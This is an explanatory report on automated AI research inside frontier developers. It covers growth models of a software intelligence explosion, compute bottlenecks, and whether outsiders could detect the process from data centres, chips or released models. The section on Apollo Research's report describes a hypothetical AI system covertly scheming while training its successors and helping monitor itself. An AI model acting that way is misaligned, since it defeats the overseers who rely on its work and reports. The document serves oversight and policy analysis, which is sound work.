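# Automated AI research inside developers' own data centres and whether outsiders could see it

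## Internal use of AI models and the argument that automated research could go unnoticed

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it built, whether or not it ever releases the model. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and a growing share of that use is research on the next model. In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose what to try next. Recursive self-improvement would occur if each system did enough of the work of building its successor to make progress self-reinforcing. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that a company could get far into this process, using chips it already owns or rents, before governments or the public knew.

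### What a developer's chips do

AI developers do nearly all their AI work on specialised processors, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), housed by the thousand in data centres. They use some of this computing capacity, or compute, for long final training runs, in which the chips adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. They use some for experiments, smaller runs that test whether a new mix of data or a different training method is worth trying at full size. They also use compute for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Some inference serves customers, and the rest serves the company's own staff, who ask a model to write code or set it to work for hours as an agent, a program that carries out a task through many steps on its own.

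Developers publish little about how they divide their chips among these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates what a disclosure might look like with an invented example in which 64% of compute goes to research on making models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to programs that screen for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. These categories are useful because the activity of the chips doesn't reveal them. An agent that rewrites training code for an engineer and a chatbot that answers a customer put much the same kind of load on the same kind of hardware. They differ in who sent the request and what happened to the answer, and the company keeps the records of both.

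A model can be useful to its developer well before it is ready for sale. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists work needed before a release, including building classifiers that block dangerous requests, designing the user interface, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model further on things customers want, such as slide design. A researcher who needs help with training code can use the model without most of this work.

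The known lags between internal use and public release are long. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the few that were public at the time. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a chart of Anthropic's models to estimate the gap in ability between the best internal and the best public model. It averaged about five points between late February and late September 2026 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any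 earlier use by a small team.

Safety has become a further reason to hold models back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates had spoken to the news site Axios. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen for commercial reasons too, because release work delays the next model and because a lag of the same length hides more progress when progress is faster. This forecast is based on incentives, and Brinton's average, which covers one company over seven months, cannot show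 whether the gap is widening.

Definitions of internal deployment differ in some details, including whether a model that is on sale can count. Stix and colleagues limit the term to systems available "exclusively" to the organisation that develops them. A 2026 workshop paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead counts any model the developer uses for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Under the narrower definition, a model no longer counts once it goes on sale, even if it is still writing code for its successor.

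### From assistance to a closed loop

Automated research comes in degrees, and arguments about it go wrong when people confuse one degree with another. AI that assists researchers does tasks that a person has specified, such as writing a function or fixing a bug. AI that leads a project works out how to reach a given goal while people supervise. In a closed loop, AI systems design, train and test their successors without needing people for any step, and only this is recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

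Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that draws on company data, is the best public account of how far one company has gone in automating AI research. It describes engineers typing all their code themselves from 2021 to 2023, then copying snippets from chatbots, then using coding agents that edited whole files, and then using agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think this multiple almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

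The essay's research results are more interesting than its code counts. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain on a real training run, but the models' scores are comparable because they all took the same test.

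Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a team closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

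Choosing the next step well is still left to people. To test how well models do it, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because the sample includes only moments where the person had chosen badly, the 64% is weak evidence about judgement in general. On a second set of 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

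Later figures from the same company fit the three degrees quite well. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements that grade its research tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, full autonomy; at AL4 the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. None of it was fully autonomous. Claude also did the grading, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the move from "collaborates" to "leads" matters because AI then starts making consequential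 decisions, such as which direction research should take.

OpenAI has announced similar goals. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it aims to have an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

None of this amounts to a closed loop. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the overall gain. If AI made four fifths of research instantaneous and left the remaining fifth unchanged, research as a whole would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already met one such limit, since people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Favaro and Clark still expect compounding gains with people setting the direction, and they consider full recursive self-improvement plausible but not inevitable.

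### Where the question comes from

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later discussed a program that rewrites its own source code, which could happen on a computer in a back room and leave no outward trace. Modern models' abilities lie instead in numbers that no programmer writes by hand, and making a better model has generally meant another training run, often on a bigger cluster of chips. Clusters need buildings, electricity and very large hardware orders, so some observers expected to see warning signs in the infrastructure. Stix and colleagues grant that such build-outs were helpful signals up to 2025, but doubt that this will last, because better algorithms can raise capability without more hardware.

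### The argument in four premises

The case that outsiders could miss the process comes down to four claims:

1. The chips a developer already has allow a large speed-up in AI research.
2. What outsiders can observe would be much the same whether people or AI systems direct the work on those chips.
3. Developers do not volunteer evidence from inside in a form that others can check.
4. The law does not compel them to provide it.

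If all four hold, self-improvement could be well advanced before outsiders knew. Because this conclusion is about what could happen, the argument would stand even if a company were in fact slow or candid.

The argument's importance depends on the claim about chips. Automated research that barely sped anything up would be just as hard to see, but few people would mind missing it. Whether the claim is true depends on whether researchers' time or experiment compute is scarcer, a question that formal models of research speed are meant to settle.

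Internal deployment is usually contrasted with product releases. Users, critics and journalists can examine a released model, and the company often responds once problems become public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that internal deployment "generates no such signals", which is slightly overstated. When a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased Claude, the public learned that the company had a very strong model in-house. Employees also talk, as the sources behind Mills's story did, and none of the four premises rules out leaks. But these disclosures are mostly about how capable a model is. They leave open how much of the research the model runs and how quickly successors follow one another.

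According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, there was "no standard procedure" for reporting on internally deployed models as of spring 2026. Anthropic then began publishing some numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. The company also says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its own risk teams. Outsiders still have difficulty checking what developers publish. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative.

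The claim about law is too strong without qualification. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* points out. But a duty to manage a risk may not include a duty to disclose how much of the research AI is doing, and only a duty to disclose this would defeat the argument that automated research could go unnoticed. Pressure for broader rules continued into the autumn of 2026, when Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

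### Apollo Research's report of April 2025

Stix and colleagues were the first to describe the problem in full, and most later work on internal deployment builds on their report or repeats its concerns. They describe a feedback loop in which a company uses its best AI system to help human researchers, the research yields a more capable system, and the company gives that system the researchers' work. The cycle then repeats with less human involvement each time. Because the company gains by adopting each improved system at once, the time for testing shrinks as the pace rises. Outsiders can notice progress in a public product by using it, but they cannot use an internal system. Stix and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion of this kind "may not produce any externally visible warning shots."

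They illustrate the scale with a short calculation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training run needs to reach a given performance. They assume it improves threefold a year, so that after t years it is E₀ × 3^t, where E₀ is the starting level. They then suppose that an AI system "triples" this progress to ninefold a year, or E₀ × 9^t. Since 9^t reaches 3 when t = 1/2, a year of progress at the old rate would take half a year.

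The arithmetic is right, but the word "triples" is misleading. Going from threefold to ninefold a year doubles the speed, since two years of progress at the old rate fit into one. Tripling the speed would mean 27-fold a year and would fit a year of the old progress into four months. The calculation also holds the faster rate constant, so it leaves out the loop in which each new system raises the rate again. The initial speed-up is assumed rather than derived from what a given stock of chips could support.

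The report then describes two dangers. One is that a system schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, while it helps train its successors and perhaps monitor itself. The other is that, without any AI misbehaving, a few executives or a single firm could use systems that no outsider knows about to gather economic and political power, up to the point of threatening an elected government. Both scenarios are hypothetical, as the report acknowledges. In 2025 it could also only suppose that models used in-house ran with weaker safeguards than public ones, and it stated that no public evidence pointed either way. By October 2026 there was testimony on the question. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

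The report also compares AI with industries in which American regulators step in before a product reaches the market. Anyone who wants to possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, for any purpose, must first register with the Department of Health and Human Services, submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and pass a security risk assessment. A manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test a new pesticide before sale, and the EPA can refuse if the safety data fall short. To try a new chemical on a limited market, a company must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people exposed.

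Stix and colleagues draw on these rules to propose that companies evaluate a model before using it internally, limit who may use it and for what, share the results with selected officials, and plan for emergencies jointly with government. These obligations would begin only when a model crosses an agreed threshold of danger.

Their own material contains a less convenient precedent. A firm that makes a new chemical in small quantities solely for research and development does not have to notify the EPA. It must assess the health risks from the information it holds and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its employees. This is about the closest chemical regulation comes to a developer using an unreleased model in its own laboratory. The exemption depends on small quantities, which limit the harm a chemical can do. A model that writes most of a company's code and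 launches its experiments is not limited in that way, so the pathogen rules, under which possession alone triggers oversight, may fit better. But those rules work because regulators can list the organisms in advance, whereas a developer often learns what a new model can do only by using it.

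## How far AI research can speed up without new chips

AI research needs labour and experiment compute. Labour covers having ideas, writing code, reading results and deciding what to try next. Experiment compute is the chip time that trial runs use. To test whether a new training method beats the old one, a researcher has to code it, train small models with both methods, usually at several sizes, and compare the results. AI agents can write the code and make the comparison, and they may choose better experiments, but the training runs still need chips. Whether a developer can greatly speed up research on its present chips therefore depends on how far extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

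Experiments already take most of the research chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

A developer can increase its AI research labour without new chips or data centres by making its software more efficient. If a better algorithm halves the computation an agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents, and those agents can look for the next improvement. Researchers call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion when it is strong enough to keep accelerating.

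### A simple growth model

Most work on this question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much compute. Let L stand for labour, E for experiment compute, and R for the research input that the two produce together:

R = L^α × E^(1−α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is labour's share of research input, so 1% more labour raises research input R by α%. If α is one third, ten times as much labour gives about 2.15 times as much research input (10^(1/3)).

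The growth rate of A, written g, is then

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to more input. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so that doubling R less than doubles the pace. Each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β, so the exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Now freeze the chips and suppose that AI agents do all the labour. E stays where it was, while L rises in proportion to A, since better software runs more agents. R is then proportional to A^α, and putting this into the second formula gives

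g proportional to A^(λα−β)

Without new hardware, progress keeps accelerating in the long run if λα−β is positive, and continues but slows if it is negative. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1) if λα−β is +0.1, and lowers it by about 7% if λα−β is −0.1.

The accelerating and fading cases look alike for some time. Suppose A is tripling every year when the number of chips stops growing. After one year, A has risen 3.2-fold in the accelerating case and 2.8-fold in the fading one. After three years, it has risen 54-fold and 17-fold. The accelerating formula reaches infinity after about nine years, which no real process would do. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that progress speeds up while outside inputs such as human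 labour and training compute stay constant.

The exponent also leaves out the initial boost when agents first take over the labour. If the takeover multiplies L by ten, with α at one third and λ at 1, the pace of progress immediately rises 2.15-fold. If λα−β is −0.1, the pace then falls by 7% with each doubling of A. It returns to its starting level after eleven doublings, a gain of about 2,000-fold, which takes nearly five years. In the first year, A rises more than eightfold instead of threefold. So a loop that is only slightly too weak to sustain itself can still deliver a great deal of progress on the same chips.

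### When experiments run short

Under the product formula for R, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Critics doubt this because machine learning is an empirical field, and even a million brilliant agents may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

Economists capture such shortages with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. The research input becomes

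R = [αL^ρ + (1−α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

where L and E are now multiples of their present levels, so both start at 1. If σ is 1, the expression turns into the product formula. If σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. Below 1, they replace each other badly, and the scarcer one sets a limit.

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the expression simplifies to R = 2/(1/L + 1/E). If E stays at 1, doubling labour raises research input from 1 to 1.33. Ten times the labour gives 1.82, and unlimited labour gives 2. The pace of software progress therefore at most doubles, and then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find (the effect of β) while extra agents no longer help.

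Apollo Research's 2025 illustration also assumed a doubling, so its scenario could still hold under a fairly severe shortage of experiments, but only briefly and at the upper limit.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling with equal weights, for values of ρ across most of the range that economists have estimated in other parts of the economy. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a weight of two thirds on experiments, close to what Epoch AI researchers infer from AI companies' spending.

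| σ | ρ | Ceiling on research input, equal weights | Ceiling, experiments weighing two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

The weights seem to matter more than Forethought assumes when it treats them as the less important setting. In the last column, raising the weight on compute from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

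For American manufacturing, economists have estimated σ at about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about six with equal weights. Epoch AI used that figure to argue that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought rejects the comparison, and some of its reasons are good. Factory studies cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also count workers without measuring changes in the workers' ability. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that replacing every researcher with one as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold.

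Forethought also argues that software gains increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of research labour. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs then grow with A, and the condition for acceleration relaxes from λα > β to λ > β. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which use up any gain in efficiency, so the number of such experiments a company can run stays the same.

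In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, and the result depended on how they measured compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024 to see how each firm's mix of research compute and staff shifted as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Using raw compute, they found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means compute and people replace each other easily. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, whose price rose faster than wages because the frontier kept moving, and the same data gave σ = −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing.

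The data cannot settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that nine times as much compute went to experiments as to final runs that year. Using the wrong ratio does not affect either value of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but both values are off if it drifted over the decade.

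Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. Forethought argues that if the sceptics were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed as a result, and it sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.8, because research staff multiplied over the same years and could have made up for a moderate shortage.

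A related question, which Josephson (2025) treats as the crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether researchers can find the important advances in small runs or whether those advances only appear at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Gundlach and others in which the efficiency of the main phase of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only as long as there was enough training compute to exploit them, and AI capabilities would stop improving on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because their employers were moving to larger scale. AI agents told to make progress on a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories do now.

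### Estimates of the loop's strength

Converting each estimate to the ratio λα/β makes them comparable. Progress on fixed chips accelerates by itself if the ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates λ/β, the ratio without labour's share, in two ways. The first counts published papers as the research input and gives central values above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide margins of error. The second uses OpenAI's accounts and staff numbers after ChatGPT's release. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. With compute taking two thirds of the research budget, λ/β is roughly 0.96. When chips are fixed, only labour's remaining third counts, so the full ratio drops to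 about 0.32.

That is far too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, and the initial speed-up would fade quickly. With λ at 1, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.15 times as fast at first, but the pace falls back to its old level within about eight months, by which time software efficiency has roughly tripled.

Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own numbers. They counted only OpenAI's own staff and chips, but OpenAI also benefits from ideas that universities and rival companies publish. Inputs in universities probably grew more slowly than in companies, so including them would raise the estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress, not a year-by-year record. The Jones model, which economists built for inputs growing by a few percent a year, puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It would predict almost instant progress from unlimited copies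 of a star researcher, although the copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill would rather see companies run trials, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR, uses ranges that Kwa describes as basically educated guesses: 0.12 to 0.35 for labour's share, 0.8 to 1 for λ and 0.3 to 1 for β. With these ranges, the formula above gives ratios from about 0.1 to just under 1.2, and only the most favourable combinations of values give a ratio above 1. Even without an explosion, the model's median forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research in late 2032, because Kwa assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing.

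Cunningham and colleagues start from the same λ/β, the return to research, which they take to be 1 because research effort and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They then ask how much software efficiency raises AI ability and how much ability raises research effort, instead of assuming that labour rises in step with A. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic modelled its own AECI. Historical data suggest that the score rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying the three effects together implies that the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

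The available evidence falls short of that. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period showed no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, according to the document published with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Passing the test would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

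Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company knows what the survey asked. One natural reading is that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. On that reading, Redwood's best guess for the true figure was about 1.55, which would be under 3% a point. METR's *Notes* point to a higher number. Kwa argued there in July 2026 that an eightfold rise in merged code implies coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

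Research effort also grows more slowly than staff productivity, because faster staff still need compute for experiments. Redwood models research effort as labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, staff working four times as fast would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast, and the gain per ECI point falls to about 5%. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast.

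Two things could still reverse this conclusion. First, an average over 16 points hides any recent steepening. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% a point, above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort was still only tripling each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the uncorrected 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster lately, which would raise the threshold again.

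Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note about the larger paper. They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. An acceleration could stop early, for example if data or experiments run short, or if agents are good only at narrow kinds of optimisation. But Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

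METR's work on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model illustrates one such limit. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The agents' result comes from a single run. If it holds generally, sustaining progress would require better agents rather than more copies of the same one.

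Forecasters have mostly treated a large acceleration as possible but unlikely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would be three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, gave 8%. Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, but it defined one as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. A five- or tenfold speed-up would fall well outside that definition but still matter a great deal.

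### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still devote more of them to research. It can move capacity from customers to experiments or to its own agents, which load the chips in much the same way as customer use does.

A developer that uses a share s of its chips for research can multiply its research compute by at most 1/s by moving the rest over. In Larsen and Dean's invented breakdown, where capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customers take 19%, giving all the customers' chips to research would add about 30%. A company with only 30% of its chips on research could more than triple its research compute. The gain comes only once, and it costs revenue that pays for future chips, so a developer would have to believe that faster research was worth more than the lost sales.

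Developers can also move chips around within their research budget. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. From such a low base, agent labour can grow many times over while taking few chips from experiments. In an idealised company where agents do all the labour on 1% of the research chips, raising their share to 11% gives eleven times as much labour and takes about a tenth of the chips used for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, research input about doubles under the product formula and rises by about 30% with σ = 0.5.

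### Limiting progress and revealing it

Redwood's figures give a rough estimate of the effect of a freeze on chips. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, progress would immediately lose that third. Staff working about 2.1 times as fast would make up the loss, since 2.1^0.55 is about 1.5 and two thirds of 1.5 is 1. If staff worked four times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as before the freeze. These rates apply at the start of the freeze. They would fall afterwards as ideas got harder to find and experiment compute no longer grew to compensate.

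Existing chips limit how fast progress can go, and perhaps how far it can get before it needs a bigger training run. If Ho and Whitfill's lab-based figures are right, the extra speed lasts months. If σ is between about 0.83 and 1, the range Forethought prefers, chip shortages hardly matter until labour has grown enormously. In either case, a developer can start automating research on the chips it already has, letting agents take over step by step. A low limit on progress only makes the later steps less rewarding.

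Even if a lack of new chips limits how much AI research can speed up, that limit does not make the speed-up visible to outsiders. A company could double its pace of research with the same buildings and processors. Outsiders would see a sign of the limit only if the company responded by ordering more chips, and AI companies order more chips anyway. Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

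A low ceiling on the speedup reduces how much a company could be hiding at any one time. With a six-month release lag, like GPT-4's, a developer whose research ran twice as fast would be ahead of its public products by a year's progress at the old pace. If its research ran ten times as fast, it would be five years ahead.

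## What outsiders can observe from data centres, power use and released models

Outsiders can see a developer's data centres even when its research is secret. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest consume as much power as small cities, and some have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Outsiders can also follow chip sales, job advertisements, published papers and the scores of released models. The second premise of the argument is that these signs would look much the same whether people or AI systems directed the research. Whether that is right depends on what each sign measures.

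### Buildings, cooling and power

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out in detail, relies mostly on heat. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment in proportion to its chips, and most modern AI data centres have that equipment outdoors. In satellite images it appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators and an electrical substation help to tell a data centre from a warehouse. The researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate

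IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gave a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

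Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure. They had tuned the model on the same cases, so this range somewhat overstates its accuracy. Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips.

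Estimating the number of chips from a building's power takes a few more assumptions. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Epoch AI usually assumes that sites outside the biggest cloud companies need 1.4 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers, which would leave 105 megawatts per building for computing. If each chip draws 1,200 watts and the rest of the server and network adds 74% to that, each building has enough power for about 50,000 chips, an estimate that doesn't depend on what the chips compute.

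Anyone can buy such images, and low-resolution ones are free. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the capacity in operation, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and most of the database is still American.

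The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI don't always agree. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*.

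Data centre construction is slow compared with changes in research. The sites Epoch AI tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A developer could hand most of its experiments to agents within a few months, and satellite images from before and after would show little change at the site.

Satellite images indicate how much power a site could use, and the utility that supplies it knows how much it does use. Drones with thermal cameras, which Epoch AI sometimes uses, can help to establish when a building starts operating. A utility might be able to tell a long training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, from customer traffic, which rises and falls with the time of day. But an experiment draws the same power whether a person or an agent launched it, and a developer that is short of chips will keep them close to fully busy either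 way.

### Chip sales and cloud contracts

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives one researcher's best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were in operation worldwide. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but the estimate assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use.

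Splitting such totals among companies is hard because developers rent much of their capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental terms are often secret. One site may also serve several purposes. Epoch AI's *Data centers* describes data centres as places that companies may use to experiment on, train and deploy models.

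A cloud provider knows more than most outsiders because it has the contract, but it has no particular reason to know whether a customer's staff or its AI agents wrote the jobs. A developer can also move rented chips from its chatbot to its research without a new contract, so reading the contracts would not reveal the change.

### Training compute and the thresholds built on it

Outsiders also estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model. With good information about the chips, they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Without it, they may have to work backwards from the model's price. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, infers a model's size from its price and from assumptions about profit margin and chip efficiency, then estimates how much training would suit a model that size. His estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series was about 3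 × 10^26 operations.

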